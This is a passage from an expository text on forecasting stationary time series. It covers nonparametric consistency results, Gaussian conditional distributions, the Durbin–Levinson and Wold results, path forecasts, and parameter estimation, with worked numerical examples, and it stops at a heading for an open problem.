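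Donald Ornstein found a method in 1978 for estimating the conditional distribution at one fixed moment from an ever longer past, and Paul Algoet extended it in 1992 to real-valued series. The problem is easier because the target stays the same as the data grow. In the Bailey–Ryabko series, the chain is at some finite height at the chosen moment, and a long enough past contains earlier visits to the next state up, which reveal its label. A forecaster who moves forward in time keeps encountering heights the chain has not reached before.

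The methods need enormous records. Morvai and colleagues discuss an earlier method by Morvai, Yakowitz and Györfi that averages k selected past outcomes. It needs a record longer than a tower of powers with about k levels. For fair coin tosses, the base of the tower can be any number between 1 and 2, and a tower of five 1.9s is about 10^78. Morvai and colleagues knew of nobody who had applied these methods to real or simulated data.

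**Success in probability.** By stationarity, the error at date n has the same distribution as the error at a fixed moment with the same amount of past. So if a method's error at a fixed moment shrinks to zero as the past grows longer, its error at date n also converges to zero in probability as n grows. Convergence in probability still allows infinitely many large errors. For example, if a large error has probability 1/n at date n, independently of other dates, large errors become less and less likely but never stop, and on average about 14 occur in the first million dates.

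Morvai and colleagues found a method that needs far less data. For a binary series with 2^20 observations, about a million, one version takes the last ten values and finds the 1,024 most recent earlier occurrences of that pattern. The share of those occurrences that were followed by a 1 is the estimated probability that the next value is 1. If all ten-value patterns are equally common, the search covers roughly the whole record. The number of past values the method matches grows only with the logarithm of the record's length. For real-valued series, the method first groups values into cells that become finer as the record grows.

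**Success on average.** Morvai and Weiss (2005), in *Forward Estimation for Ergodic Time Series*, proved that a counting rule succeeds both on average and in probability. It uses the longest recent pattern that has occurred at least √n times in n observations, up to a maximum length of 0.1 × log n, where the base of the logarithm is the number of possible values. For a binary series, this maximum is only one lag with a million observations, and it reaches ten lags only with 2^100 observations, about 10^30.

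The same rule also succeeds at every future date if the conditional probability is a continuous function of the past, meaning that any two histories that agree on enough recent values have nearly the same conditional probabilities. A Bailey–Ryabko series built against this rule must violate this condition. During a long climb, two histories can share many recent labels while the chain is at different heights, so the next label may differ.

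Point forecasts have a matching result. Györfi (2009), in *Nonparametric sequential prediction of stationary time series*, describes a method whose average squared error converges to the lowest possible value for every stationary ergodic series with a known bound. It runs many simple counting predictors, with different numbers of lags and cell sizes, and averages their forecasts, giving more weight to those that have done well so far. For outcomes between −B and B, its average squared error after n dates is at most that of any one of these predictors plus

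8B² × log(1/q) / n,

where q is that predictor's initial weight. If B is 1, q is 1/100 and n is 10,000, the extra term is 0.004.

Forecasts that succeed on average are good enough for many users. Al-Najjar and Shmaya show that someone who repeatedly makes decisions with bounded payoffs, and cares about the average payoff over a long period, does almost as well with such forecasts as with the true probabilities. But they are inadequate for someone whose largest losses come in unprecedented situations, because that is when the errors in the Bailey–Ryabko series occur.

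None of these guarantees comes with a convergence rate that holds for all stationary series, but rates are known for narrower classes. Han and colleagues (2024) study renewal processes, such as a daily record of whether a driver had an accident, in which the gaps between accidents are independent draws from an unknown distribution. The relevant past goes back to the last accident, which can be arbitrarily long ago, and the gap distribution can have any shape with a finite mean. Even so, the smallest worst-case excess log score any forecaster can achieve shrinks as 1/√n.

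### A random but permanent level

A series can be forecast well even if it is not ergodic. In the earlier example, every value is a number C, drawn once from a standard normal distribution, plus independent standard normal noise. If C is 1.3, a forecaster can never learn the expected value of 0 from the record.

The forecaster doesn't need to know that. The histogram of this record converges to a normal distribution with mean 1.3 and variance 1, which is the right forecast for the next value. The marginal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2, would be a worse forecast. After 100 observations, a forecaster who knows the distributions of C and the noise, but not the value of C, has an expected log score only 0.005 higher than one who knows C.

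*Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (Shalizi and Kontorovich, 2013) explains why this holds more generally. A stationary process that is not ergodic is a mixture of ergodic ones. A single component generates the entire record, so the forecaster needs to predict only that component. Al-Najjar and Shmaya proved that if forecasters start with a probability distribution over the possible components and update it as data arrive, their forecasts come arbitrarily close to those they would make if they knew the component, except on a share of dates that shrinks to zero. Morvai and Weiss's counting results do not need ergodicity either.

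### When the process changes

Nonstationarity does more damage. The counting estimator pools outcomes that followed the same pattern at different dates, as if they came from one distribution. If the probability of rain after two wet days rose from 0.3 to 0.7 halfway through the record, the estimate would be about 0.5, which is wrong for both halves. The forecaster could count only recent dates, but then the usable record would stop growing. If the conditional distribution changes every 10,000 steps, a forecaster using ten binary lags will never have more than about ten usable cases per pattern, on average.

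Some departures from stationarity are harmless. Al-Najjar and Shmaya extend their result to series that begin in an unusual way but then follow stationary rules, such as a finite-state Markov chain that starts in a known state. A random walk is not stationary, but its steps are, so a forecaster can estimate the distribution of the steps and shift it by the latest value to forecast the next one.

There is no general remedy, however. Ryabko and Ryabko (2015) asked whether a single predictor can work on every series that at least one stationary ergodic process predicts well, even if the series itself is not stationary. These series include every fixed sequence of zeros and ones, because for any such sequence they construct a stationary process that gives its first n terms a probability of at least a constant divided by (n + 1)², so the average log score per term goes to zero. But for any single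 predictor, there is a sequence in which every term had a forecast probability of at most 1/2, so the predictor does no better on it than giving each outcome probability 1/2.

Györfi's bound on the combined forecast holds for every bounded sequence of outcomes, random or not, so it applies however the process changes. The combined forecast will be nearly as good as the best of the simple predictors on the same record, but if the process keeps changing, all of them may be poor.

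## The conditional distribution of a stationary Gaussian process

Stationarity and ergodicity alone guarantee only that forecasts will succeed slowly or on average. Under the much stronger assumption that the series is a stationary Gaussian process with known parameters, a short calculation gives the full forecast distribution after any history.

### What defines the process

The values of a Gaussian process are jointly normal, so the mean at each time and the covariance between each pair of times define the process (Saad and Walker, 2026, *Probabilistic Seasonality*). If the process is also stationary, these reduce to a constant mean μ and the autocovariance function γ(0), γ(1), γ(2), …, where γ(0) is the variance.

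The mean and variance, which Tong and Wang offer as an example of a finite set of parameters, are enough only if the values are independent. Consider three processes that all have mean 0 and variance 2.78:

- If the values are independent, the next value after a 2 has mean 0 and variance 2.78.
- In the running example, X(t) = 0.8 X(t−1) + Z(t), it has mean 1.6 and variance 1.
- If the coefficient is −0.8 instead of 0.8, it has mean −1.6 and variance 1.

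The processes differ only in their autocovariances at lags 1 and above. A general stationary Gaussian process has infinitely many of these, so assuming normality alone does not give a parametric model. The running example has few parameters because its autocovariances follow the rule γ(j) = 2.78 × 0.8^j.

### Deriving the forecast distribution

Suppose that μ is 0. (If it isn't, subtract it from every value and add it back to the forecast.) The forecaster has seen x(1), …, x(t) and wants the distribution of X(t+h). Take a weighted sum of the history, with weight w1 on the latest value, w2 on the one before and so on, and call the error E:

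E = X(t+h) − w1 X(t) − w2 X(t−1) − … − wt X(1).

The derivation has three steps.

1. Choose the weights so that E has zero covariance with every observed value. This gives one linear equation for each observed value. The equation for the i-th most recent value is w1 γ(i−1) + w2 γ(i−2) + … + wt γ(i−t) = γ(h+i−1), where γ(−j) means the same as γ(j).
2. E is a weighted sum of jointly normal variables, so E and the history are jointly normal. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so E is independent of the whole history.
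3. Learning the history therefore doesn't change the distribution of E. It only turns the weighted sum into a known number. X(t+h) is that number plus E.

The conditional distribution is therefore normal. Its mean is the weighted sum, which is linear in the history, and its variance is the variance of E,

γ(0) − w1 γ(h) − w2 γ(h+1) − … − wt γ(h+t−1).

The conditional variance depends on the horizon and on the number of observations, but not on the observed values x(1), …, x(t) themselves.

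With one observed value and h = 1, the only equation is w1 × 2.78 = 2.22, so w1 = 0.8. The conditional variance is 2.78 − 0.8 × 2.22 = 1, which matches the rule in the running example.

Textbooks usually write the result with matrices. Let R be the table of autocovariances among the observed values, c the list of covariances between the future value and each observed one, and x the list of observed values. The conditional distribution is then normal with

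mean μ + cᵀR⁻¹(x − μ) and variance γ(0) − cᵀR⁻¹c.

Albatross' *Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, a documentation page for a software library, gives the general formula for any two groups of jointly normal variables. The same formula gives the joint distribution of several future values, with a covariance matrix in place of the variance.

The second step requires normality. Without it, the same weights still give the best linear forecast under squared error, but E can depend on the history even when its covariance with the history is zero. For example, the daily variable Z in Gneiting's simulated asset market has zero covariance with its own past, but its turbulent days cluster. Such series need other parametric families.

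### The point forecast plus one number per horizon

Let m be the conditional mean at horizon h and s(h) the square root of the conditional variance. The entire forecast distribution is

F(x | history) = Φ((x − m) / s(h)),

where Φ is the distribution function of a standard normal variable. Without the Gaussian assumption, F could change with the history in any way, including its width and shape. With it, only the centre moves. A forecaster who can already issue the conditional mean needs just one more number for each horizon to issue the full distribution.

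This also solves the problem of having only one outcome per history. Here are three moments from a record of the running example:

| Latest value | Forecast mean | Next value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.9 | −1.1 |
| 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

The three outcomes are single draws from three different distributions, but the three errors are all draws from the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. One-step errors at different dates are also independent, because each is independent of everything that came before it. The errors therefore behave like repetitions of one experiment, even though the histories never repeat.

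Pooling only similar histories left about 23 usable cases in a record of 1,000 values, so the estimated chance that the next value after a 2 is at most 2 had a standard error of about 0.10. A forecaster who knows that the coefficient is 0.8 can instead estimate this chance by the share of all 999 errors that are at most 0.4, since 0.8 × 2 + 0.4 = 2. This estimate has a standard error of 0.015, and the forecaster could make it even if the record contained no value near 2.

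Errors at longer horizons also share one distribution, but they are not independent across dates. Two-step errors from consecutive dates have one shock in common, and in the running example their correlation is 0.49. A thousand such errors therefore carry less information about the spread than a thousand independent draws.

Pooling the errors assumes that their size does not depend on the history. If it does, the pooled errors show an average spread, which is too wide after some histories and too narrow after others.

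### The running example at longer horizons

Applying the rule h times gives

X(t+h) = 0.8^h X(t) + Z(t+h) + 0.8 Z(t+h−1) + … + 0.8^(h−1) Z(t+1).

The first term is known and the rest is the error, which has variance 1 + 0.64 + 0.64² + … (h terms). If the latest value is 2, the forecasts are as follows.

| Steps ahead | Mean | Variance | 90% interval | Chance of exceeding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
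| 1 | 1.60 | 1.00 | −0.04 to 3.24 | 8.1% |
| 2 | 1.28 | 1.64 | −0.83 to 3.39 | 9.0% |
| 5 | 0.66 | 2.48 | −1.93 to 3.25 | 6.8% |
| 10 | 0.21 | 2.75 | −2.51 to 2.94 | 4.6% |
| Long run | 0 | 2.78 | −2.74 to 2.74 | 3.6% |

The mean moves a fifth of the way to 0 at each step. The gap between the variance and its long-run value of 2.78 shrinks faster, by 36 per cent per step, so the variance reaches 89 per cent of that value five steps ahead. The chance of exceeding 3 is highest two steps ahead, because at first the growing spread raises it more than the falling mean lowers it.

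For a normal distribution, the lowest possible expected CRPS is 0.564 times the standard deviation. This minimum therefore rises from 0.564 one step ahead to 0.89 five steps ahead and 0.94 in the long run. Five steps ahead, even a perfect forecaster scores little better than one who always issues the long-run distribution.

### The Durbin–Levinson recursion

Finding the weights for a history of 1,000 values means solving 1,000 equations. The Durbin–Levinson recursion builds the one-step forecast by adding one past value at a time. Bingham (2011), in *Szegö's Theorem and its Probabilistic Descendants*, notes that the amount of computation it needs grows with the square of the history's length, whereas one might expect growth with the cube for a general system of equations.

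Let w(n,1), …, w(n,n) be the weights when the forecaster uses the latest n values, and v(n) the variance of the error. The recursion starts with no past values and v(0) = γ(0). To go from n values to n + 1:

1. Compute α(n+1) = [γ(n+1) − w(n,1) γ(n) − … − w(n,n) γ(1)] / v(n). This is the weight on the newly added, oldest value.
2. Adjust the other weights: w(n+1, j) = w(n, j) − α(n+1) w(n, n+1−j).
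3. Reduce the variance: v(n+1) = v(n) × (1 − α(n+1)²).

The partial autocorrelation at lag n, α(n), is the correlation between two values n steps apart after removing what the values between them can predict. Its square is the fraction by which the variance of the forecast error falls when the forecast uses the last n values instead of the last n − 1.

In the running example, the first step gives α(1) = 2.22/2.78 = 0.8 and v(1) = 2.78 × 0.36 = 1. The second gives α(2) = (1.78 − 0.8 × 2.22)/1 = 0, so the second most recent value gets no weight and the variance stays at 1. All later partial autocorrelations are also zero, so the autocovariances alone are enough to show that the conditional distribution depends only on the latest value.

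Györfi and Sancetta, in *An open problem on strongly consistent learning of the best prediction*, discuss a Gaussian series that behaves very differently, Y(t) = Z(t) − Z(t−1), where Z(t) is the shock at time t. Its variance is 2, its autocovariance at lag 1 is −1, and its autocovariances at longer lags are 0.

| Past values used | Partial autocorrelation | Weights, latest value first | Error variance |
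|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 2 |
| 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1.50 |
| 2 | −1/3 | −2/3, −1/3 | 1.33 |
| 3 | −1/4 | −3/4, −1/2, −1/4 | 1.25 |

Values two or more steps apart are uncorrelated, but every additional past value still improves the forecast because it helps estimate the last shock, Z(t), which cannot be observed directly. With n past values, the forecast error variance is 1 + 1/(n+1), or 1.01 when n = 99.

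Partial autocorrelations also show which autocovariances are possible. For example, no stationary series can have a correlation of 0.9 at lag 1 and 0 at lag 2, because the recursion would give α(2) = (0 − 0.81)/0.19 = −4.3, which cannot be a correlation. Bingham explains that partial autocorrelations have no restrictions of this kind. By a theorem of Samuel Verblunsky from the 1930s, every sequence of numbers strictly between −1 and 1 is the partial autocorrelation sequence of some stationary process.

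### The Wold decomposition

Herman Wold showed in 1938 that any stationary series with mean zero is the sum of two uncorrelated parts. One part is perfectly predictable from the infinite past by a linear rule. The other is a weighted sum of present and past innovations,

a(0) e(t) + a(1) e(t−1) + a(2) e(t−2) + …,

where the innovations e(t) are uncorrelated with one another and the squared weights have a finite sum. If the series is Gaussian, the two parts are independent of each other, and the innovations are independent normal draws, as Györfi and Sancetta note.

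The running example has no predictable part. Its innovations are the shocks, and its weights are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on. The squared weights sum to 1/(1 − 0.64) ≈ 2.78, the long-run variance.

The decomposition gives the forecast variance at every horizon. A forecaster who knows the infinite past knows all the innovations up to now, so the error h steps ahead consists of the h innovations still to come. With innovations of variance σ², its variance is

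σ² × [a(0)² + a(1)² + … + a(h−1)²].

For h = 5 in the running example, the error variance is 1 + 0.64 + 0.41 + 0.26 + 0.17 = 2.48, as in the table of horizons. In the series of differences, the weights are 1, −1 and then all 0, so the error variance is 1 at one step and 2 at every longer horizon, where past values don't improve the forecast.

As h grows, the sum approaches the variance of the unpredictable part. Babayan and Ginovyan (2022), in *Asymptotic behavior of the prediction error for stationary sequences*, state that the error variance tends to the variance of the whole series if and only if the series has no perfectly predictable part. The earlier series with a permanent random level C has such a part, so its forecast variance stays below the marginal variance even a thousand steps ahead.

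The predictable part can also vary over time. Suppose V(t) = A cos(λt) + B sin(λt), where λ is a known number between 0 and π, and A and B are independent standard normal draws made once. This series is stationary and Gaussian, and it satisfies V(t+1) = 2 cos(λ) V(t) − V(t−1), so two consecutive observations are enough to forecast every later value without error. Probabilists call such a series deterministic even though A and B are random.

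Wold's theorem does not require normality, but without normality the innovations are guaranteed only to be uncorrelated. The spread or shape of the next innovation may then depend on the past in ways the theorem does not describe, and the errors may not be repeated draws from one distribution.

### The smallest possible one-step error

How accurate could a one-step forecast be if the record went back forever? The Kolmogorov–Szegő formula answers this from the spectral density f(λ), which shows how the variance of a series is spread over cycles of different frequencies. The frequency λ runs from −π to π, slow cycles are near 0, and the total area under f is γ(0). The smallest error variance that a linear forecast can reach is

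σ² = 2π × exp( (1/2π) ∫ ln f(λ) dλ ).

Bingham's version has no 2π because he scales the density differently. Gábor Szegő proved the mathematical core in 1920, and Andrey Kolmogorov connected it with forecasting in 1941.

The formula is easier to read in terms of g(λ) = 2πf(λ). The ordinary average of g over all frequencies is the variance of the series. Its geometric average, the exponential of the average of log g, is the smallest error variance. A geometric average is never larger than an ordinary one, and the two are equal only if g is constant, in which case all frequencies contribute equally and past values do not improve the forecast. A forecaster can predict more of the variance when the spectrum is more uneven.

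For the running example,

g(λ) = 1 / (1.64 − 1.6 cos λ).

The function g is 25 at frequency 0 and 0.31 at frequency π, so slow movements dominate. Its ordinary average is 2.78. To find its geometric average, we can write the denominator as |1 − 0.8e^(−iλ)|². The logarithm of 1 − 0.8e^(−iλ) expands into a series of waves, −0.8e^(−iλ) − 0.32e^(−2iλ) − …, each of which averages to zero over a full cycle. The average logarithm of g is therefore 0, and the smallest error variance is exp(0) = 1, which matches the variance of the shock Z(t). Numerically, the geometric average of g over just twelve equally spaced frequencies is already 1.01.

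For the series of differences, g(λ) = 2 − 2 cos λ, which is zero at frequency 0. Its average logarithm is also 0, so the limit is again 1, matching the limit of the recursion's 1 + 1/(n+1). The zero at a single frequency does not make the error variance zero, because the logarithm still has a finite average. If the density is zero over a band of frequencies, the average logarithm is minus infinity and the smallest error variance is zero. Babayan and Ginovyan point out that a theoretical model of ocean waves raised by storms has a spectrum that allows perfect prediction. Such prediction requires the infinite past and the exact autocovariances.

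The formula's bound applies only to linear forecasts. For example, a series can start from a random number between 0 and 1, with each later value equal to 4x(1 − x), where x is the previous value. If the starting number has the distribution that makes the series stationary, all the autocovariances except the variance are zero, so g is constant and the best linear forecast is the mean. But anyone who knows the rule can compute the next value exactly. In a Gaussian process, no forecast has a smaller mean squared error than the best linear one, because the conditional mean is linear.

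*Fundamental Limits of Prediction, Generalization, and Recursion* (Fang and Zhu, 2020) derives a lower bound on expected squared error that holds for every forecasting method and every distribution with a density. The bound is exp(2H)/(2πe), where H is the conditional entropy of the next value given the past, a measure of its remaining randomness, in natural logarithms. For a Gaussian process with a long past, this equals the Kolmogorov–Szegő value, so a neural network cannot beat the linear forecast of the running example, however much data it has. A forecast reaches the bound only if its errors are normal and independent of the past, the same properties that make Gaussian errors repeated draws.

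### From single steps to whole paths

As the earlier example of losses over five days illustrated, the distributions for the separate steps do not determine the distribution of their total. Suppose that the running example is a firm's demand, measured from a baseline, and that the latest value is 2. The firm wants the distribution of total demand over the next two periods. The two forecast errors are

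Z(t+1) and 0.8 Z(t+1) + Z(t+2).

The one-step and two-step forecast errors both contain the first shock, Z(t+1). Their sum is 1.8 Z(t+1) + Z(t+2), which has variance 3.24 + 1 = 4.24. Treating the errors as independent would mean adding their variances, 1 and 1.64, to get 2.64. That is too small by 1.6, which is twice the errors' covariance of 0.8.

Both calculations give a mean total of 1.6 + 1.28 = 2.88, so the mistake changes the probabilities but not the point forecast. The true chance that the total exceeds 6 is 6.5 per cent, but the calculation that assumes independence gives 2.7 per cent. Its 90 per cent interval covers the total only 81 per cent of the time.

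The mistake grows with the number of steps. Saoud, Kourentzes and Boylan (2021), in *Approximations for the Lead Time Variance*, studied it because firms set safety stocks, their reserve against unexpectedly high demand, from the variance of total demand until the next delivery. Textbooks often recommend multiplying the one-step variance by the number of periods. Applying that shortcut, the sum of the separate variances and the exact formula to the running example gives:

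| Periods in the total | One-step variance × periods | Sum of separate variances | True variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.64 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 9.48 | 30.21 |

Over five periods, the true standard deviation is 5.5, while the shortcut gives 2.2. Saoud and colleagues stress that the correlations arise even when the forecaster knows the model and its parameters exactly. The shortcut is correct if demand is independent from period to period.

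Dependence can also narrow the distribution of the total. If the coefficient were −0.8, the separate variances would still be 1 and 1.64, but a high value would tend to precede a low one, and the variance of the two-period total would be only 1.04. Two errors with variances 1 and 1.64 can have any correlation from −1 to 1, so the variance of their sum can be anywhere from 0.08 to 5.20. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove more generally that infinitely many joint distributions share the same step-by-step distributions but differ in what they imply about the path.

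For other questions, wrongly assuming independence gives an error in the opposite direction. In the running example, the chance that at least one of the next two values exceeds 3 is 13.7 per cent, but treating the steps as independent gives 16.3 per cent. The true chance is lower because the two values tend to exceed 3 together. The chance that both values fall inside their own 90 per cent intervals is 83 per cent, so a band that should contain the whole path with 90 per cent probability has to be wider than the separate intervals.

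Scoring each step separately doesn't expose a wrong assumption about the dependence between steps, because a forecaster who issues the right distribution for every step still gets the lowest expected CRPS at each one. An evaluator can instead use the energy score, which extends the CRPS formula E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′| to whole paths by replacing absolute differences with distances between paths.

For a Gaussian process with known parameters, the joint normal distribution directly gives the variance of any sum of future values. Maxima and threshold crossings are harder, so forecasters usually simulate them. They draw random shocks, use the model to turn them into a complete future path, repeat this thousands of times and count how often the event occurs. With 10,000 paths, the standard error for an event with a 13.7 per cent chance is about 0.3 percentage points.

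OTexts' *Prediction intervals for aggregates* uses simulation to forecast total Australian gas production over six months. The 10,000 simulated paths had an average total of 281.7, almost the same as the 281.8 from adding up the six monthly forecasts. The simulated totals also gave an 80 per cent interval of 263 to 301. Adding up the monthly intervals would not give a correct interval for the total.

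Many modern forecasting programs cannot do this without an extra assumption. Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed pretrained time-series models and found that two thirds issue only point forecasts or a separate parametric distribution for each step. *PathFM* (2026) describes a newer model, PathFM, that generates paths directly. Each draw of random noise produces one complete future, and the user computes the sum, maximum or other quantity of interest for each path.

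## Estimating the Gaussian model from one record

The formulas for the conditional distribution of a Gaussian series use its true autocovariances. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate them from the same record that supplies the history.

### Counting the unknowns

Suppose the record has 100 values, and the forecaster assumes only that they are jointly normal with mean 0. Their 100 × 100 covariance matrix is symmetric, so it has 100 × 101 / 2 = 5,050 distinct entries to estimate, and the record is a single draw from the distribution.

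Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that give the observed data the highest density, has no solution here. Let x be the record written as a column of numbers, I the identity matrix and ε a small positive number. If the covariance matrix is xxᵀ + εI, the density of the record grows without limit as ε shrinks to zero. In the limit, the only possible records are multiples of the observed one. Knowing the 5,050 entries exactly would still not give a forecast, because the covariances between the next value and the 100 observed ones are also unknown.

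Under stationarity, the covariance between two values depends only on how many steps apart they are, which leaves 100 autocovariances to estimate, γ(0) to γ(99). The forecaster can estimate each one by averaging over the pairs at that distance. The record contains 99 pairs of neighbours but only one pair 99 steps apart. It contains no pairs 100 steps apart, although a forecast that uses the whole record also needs γ(100). The estimates at long lags are mostly noise. In the running example, X(t) = 0.8 X(t−1) + Z(t), the true correlation at lag 20 is 0.01, and its estimate from 100 values has a standard error of about 0.2.

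A parametric form replaces the separate autocovariances with a formula. In an autoregression of order p, or AR(p), each value is a weighted sum of the previous p values plus a new shock. In a moving average of order q, or MA(q), each value is the current shock plus a weighted sum of the previous q shocks, so the autocovariances are zero beyond lag q. A covariance kernel gives the covariance of two values as a function of their times. One example is the gamma-exponential kernel, σ² exp(−(j/ℓ)^g) at lag j, where σ² is the variance, ℓ sets how quickly the dependence fades and g sets the shape of the decay. The running example uses this kernel with σ² = 2.78, ℓ = 4.48 and g = 1.

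| Assumption about 100 values with mean 0 | Unknown numbers |
|---|---|
| Jointly normal | 5,050 |
| Also stationary | 100 |
| AR(10) | 11 |
| Gamma-exponential kernel | 3 |
| AR(1) or MA(1) | 2 |

### Yule–Walker estimation

The best linear weights solve a set of equations in the autocovariances. Yule–Walker estimation solves the same equations with estimated autocovariances in place of the true ones. The usual estimate at lag j is the sum of the products x(t)x(t+j) over all pairs in the record, divided by the record length n. Dividing by n instead of the number of pairs pulls the estimates at long lags towards zero, but it guarantees that the estimates are the autocovariances of some stationary process.

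For an AR(1), the only equation gives the coefficient as the estimate of γ(1) divided by the estimate of γ(0). Suppose a record of 100 values from the running example gives estimates of 2.50 for γ(0) and 1.90 for γ(1). The estimated coefficient is 1.90/2.50 = 0.76, and the estimated shock variance is 2.50 × (1 − 0.76²) = 1.06. After a value of 2, the forecast is normal with mean 1.52 and standard deviation 1.03, compared with 1.6 and 1 under the true rule.

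These estimates converge to the true values if the averages in them do. Györfi and Sancetta cite the result that a stationary Gaussian process is ergodic if its autocovariances tend to zero as the lag grows. The series with a permanent random level C fails this condition because its autocovariance is 1 at every positive lag.

Matching autocovariances works less well for moving averages. An MA(1) with coefficient b has lag-1 correlation b/(1 + b²), which lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so no value of b fits an estimated correlation of −0.53. For the series Z(t) − Z(t−1), where b = −1 and the true correlation is −0.5, the estimate falls below −0.5 in roughly half of all records.

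### Maximum likelihood

The density of a whole record is the density of its first value times the density of each later value given the ones before it. For an AR(1) with coefficient φ and shock variance σ², the logarithm of that product is the sum, over the dates from 2 to n, of

−½ ln(2πσ²) − (x(t) − φx(t−1))² / (2σ²),

plus a similar term for the first value, which has variance σ²/(1 − φ²). Maximum likelihood chooses the φ and σ² that make the total largest. The same calculation works for moving averages and kernels, because the Durbin–Levinson recursion supplies the mean and variance of each one-step forecast for any autocovariance function.

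If we leave out the first value's term, the best φ is the least-squares coefficient, the sum of x(t)x(t−1) divided by the sum of x(t−1)². Substituting x(t) = 0.8x(t−1) + Z(t) shows that its error is

(sum of x(t−1)Z(t)) / (sum of x(t−1)²).

Each term in the numerator has mean 0 and variance 2.78, and the terms are uncorrelated, so the numerator has variance 2.78n. The denominator is close to 2.78n. The variance of the error is therefore about 1/(2.78n) = 0.36/n. With 100 observations this is 0.0036, and the standard error is 0.06.

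An estimate will therefore usually fall between 0.68 and 0.92. It also tends to be too low, by about 0.016 if the mean is known and about 0.034 if the forecaster estimates the mean too.

These errors have little effect on tomorrow's forecast but a large effect on long-run forecasts. With shock variance 1, a coefficient of 0.68 implies a long-run variance of 1.9, and a coefficient of 0.92 implies 6.5. The true long-run chance of a value above 5 is one in 740, but the estimated chance is about one in 8,000 with a coefficient of 0.68 and one in 40 with 0.92.

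### Plug-in and predictive distributions

A plug-in forecast treats the estimated parameters as if they were the true ones. If the latest value is x, the error of the one-step forecast is the new shock plus the coefficient's error times x. With 100 observations, its variance is about

1 + 0.0036x².

The forecast error variance is 1.01 after a value of 2 and 1.09 after a value of 5. An error in the estimated coefficient adds most to the forecast error after an extreme value, but the plug-in interval has the same width after every history. The average of x² is 2.78, so the average error variance is 1 + 0.0036 × 2.78 = 1.01, or 1 + 1/n. By the same argument, the average error variance for an autoregression with p coefficients is (1 + p/n) times the shock variance.

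The forecaster also underestimates the shock variance. A rule with p estimated coefficients fits some of the noise in the record, so its average squared error on that record is about (1 − p/n) times the true variance. This is a second reason the plug-in interval is too narrow.

If an AR(10) is fitted to 50 outcomes and the true shock variance is 1, the estimated variance is about 0.8, so the nominal 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 × √0.8 = 1.75 on either side of the forecast. The actual forecast errors have variance 1.2 and standard deviation 1.095. The interval therefore covers 1.75/1.095 = 1.60 standard deviations on each side, and a normal variable falls within that range 89 per cent of the time.

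| Coefficients | Outcomes | Actual error variance | Average estimated variance | Coverage of nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 94.8% |
| 10 | 200 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 93.8% |
| 10 | 100 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 92.4% |
| 10 | 50 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 89.0% |

Underestimating the shock variance alone would reduce coverage to 92 per cent, and coefficient errors alone would reduce it to 93 per cent, so the two contribute about equally. These approximations improve as n grows. With 50 outcomes, the estimated variance varies from record to record, which lowers coverage to about 88 per cent.

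A Bayesian forecaster avoids treating estimates as facts. The forecaster starts with a prior distribution over the parameters, updates it with the record to get a posterior distribution, and averages the forecast distributions of all possible parameter values, weighted by the posterior. This average is the Bayesian predictive distribution:

p(y | history) = ∫ p(y | history, θ) p(θ | history) dθ,

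where θ stands for the parameters. For someone who believes the prior and the model, it is the conditional distribution of the next value, so by the definition of a proper score no other forecast has a lower expected penalty.

For an autoregression with a flat prior on the coefficients and on the logarithm of the shock variance, the predictive distribution is a Student t, which is like a normal with heavier tails. It has the same centre as the plug-in forecast but a larger spread, which grows when the latest values are extreme. In the AR(10) example, the 95 per cent interval extends about 2.2 on either side of the centre, compared with 1.75 for the plug-in interval, and its coverage is close to 95 per cent.

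The wider interval corrects the stated uncertainty, but it can't make the centre more accurate. With known parameters, the expected CRPS would be 0.564. A plug-in normal forecast with variance 0.8 has an expected CRPS of about 0.624, and using the correct error variance of 1.2 lowers it only to 0.618. The correction raises coverage by six percentage points, but an evaluator who looked only at the CRPS would hardly notice it. Bayesian averaging also accounts only for uncertainty within the chosen family, so the predictive distribution can still be badly wrong if no member of the family is right.

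### Letting the number of lags grow

An AR(p) with fixed p can't be right for every stationary Gaussian series. A forecaster who does not want to assume a fixed number of parameters can fit an autoregression by least squares and use more lags as the record grows. Györfi and Sancetta split the error of such a forecast into two parts:

- The approximation error is the difference between the conditional mean given the whole history and the conditional mean given the last k values.
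- The estimation error is the difference between the conditional mean given the last k values and its estimate from the data.

Increasing the number of lags, k, reduces the approximation error and generally increases the estimation error. If k grows without limit, however slowly, the average squared approximation error tends to zero for every stationary process. This does not rule out large approximation errors at infinitely many dates.

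Schäfer (2002), in *Strongly consistent online forecasting of centered Gaussian processes*, constructed a predictor whose estimation error tends to zero with probability one. The series must be stationary, ergodic and Gaussian with mean 0, and the absolute values of the weights in its Wold decomposition must have a finite sum. In the running example, the weights 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on sum to 5. Schäfer's predictor fits the autoregression by least squares and caps extreme past values at a limit that rises with the length of the record. Under further conditions the approximation error also vanishes, so the forecast converges to the conditional mean given the whole past. One sufficient condition, as Györfi and Sancetta report, is a spectral density that stays above some positive number at all frequencies. The forecaster can then use n^(1/4) lags for n observations, which is 10 for 10,000 observations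 and about 32 for a million.

Some stationary series have Wold weights whose squares have a finite sum but whose absolute values don't. If the weight on the shock j steps back is j^(−0.6), the autocovariances decay so slowly that the variance of an average of n values shrinks only as n^(−0.2). Halving the average's standard error then takes about a thousand times as much data. Györfi and Sancetta point out that estimated autocovariances can converge at similarly slow rates, which makes the estimation error hard to control.

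Sancetta (2017), in *Consistency Results for Stationary Autoregressive Processes with Constrained Coefficients*, called Schäfer's theorem "perhaps the strongest result possible" of its kind, and proved a weaker form of convergence for a method that is easier to apply. The method adds to the least-squares criterion a penalty that rises with the lag, so distant values get large weights only if the data strongly support them. The number of lags can then be of the same order as the sample size. Sancetta assumes that the true coefficients shrink fast enough with the lag and that the shocks are independent with a finite fourth moment, though not necessarily normal. If the coefficients shrink at a rate that corresponds to a penalty proportional to the square of the lag, the error in the full set of coefficients can fall almost as fast as n^(−1/3). The forecasts converge to the conditional mean in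 probability.

### An open problem

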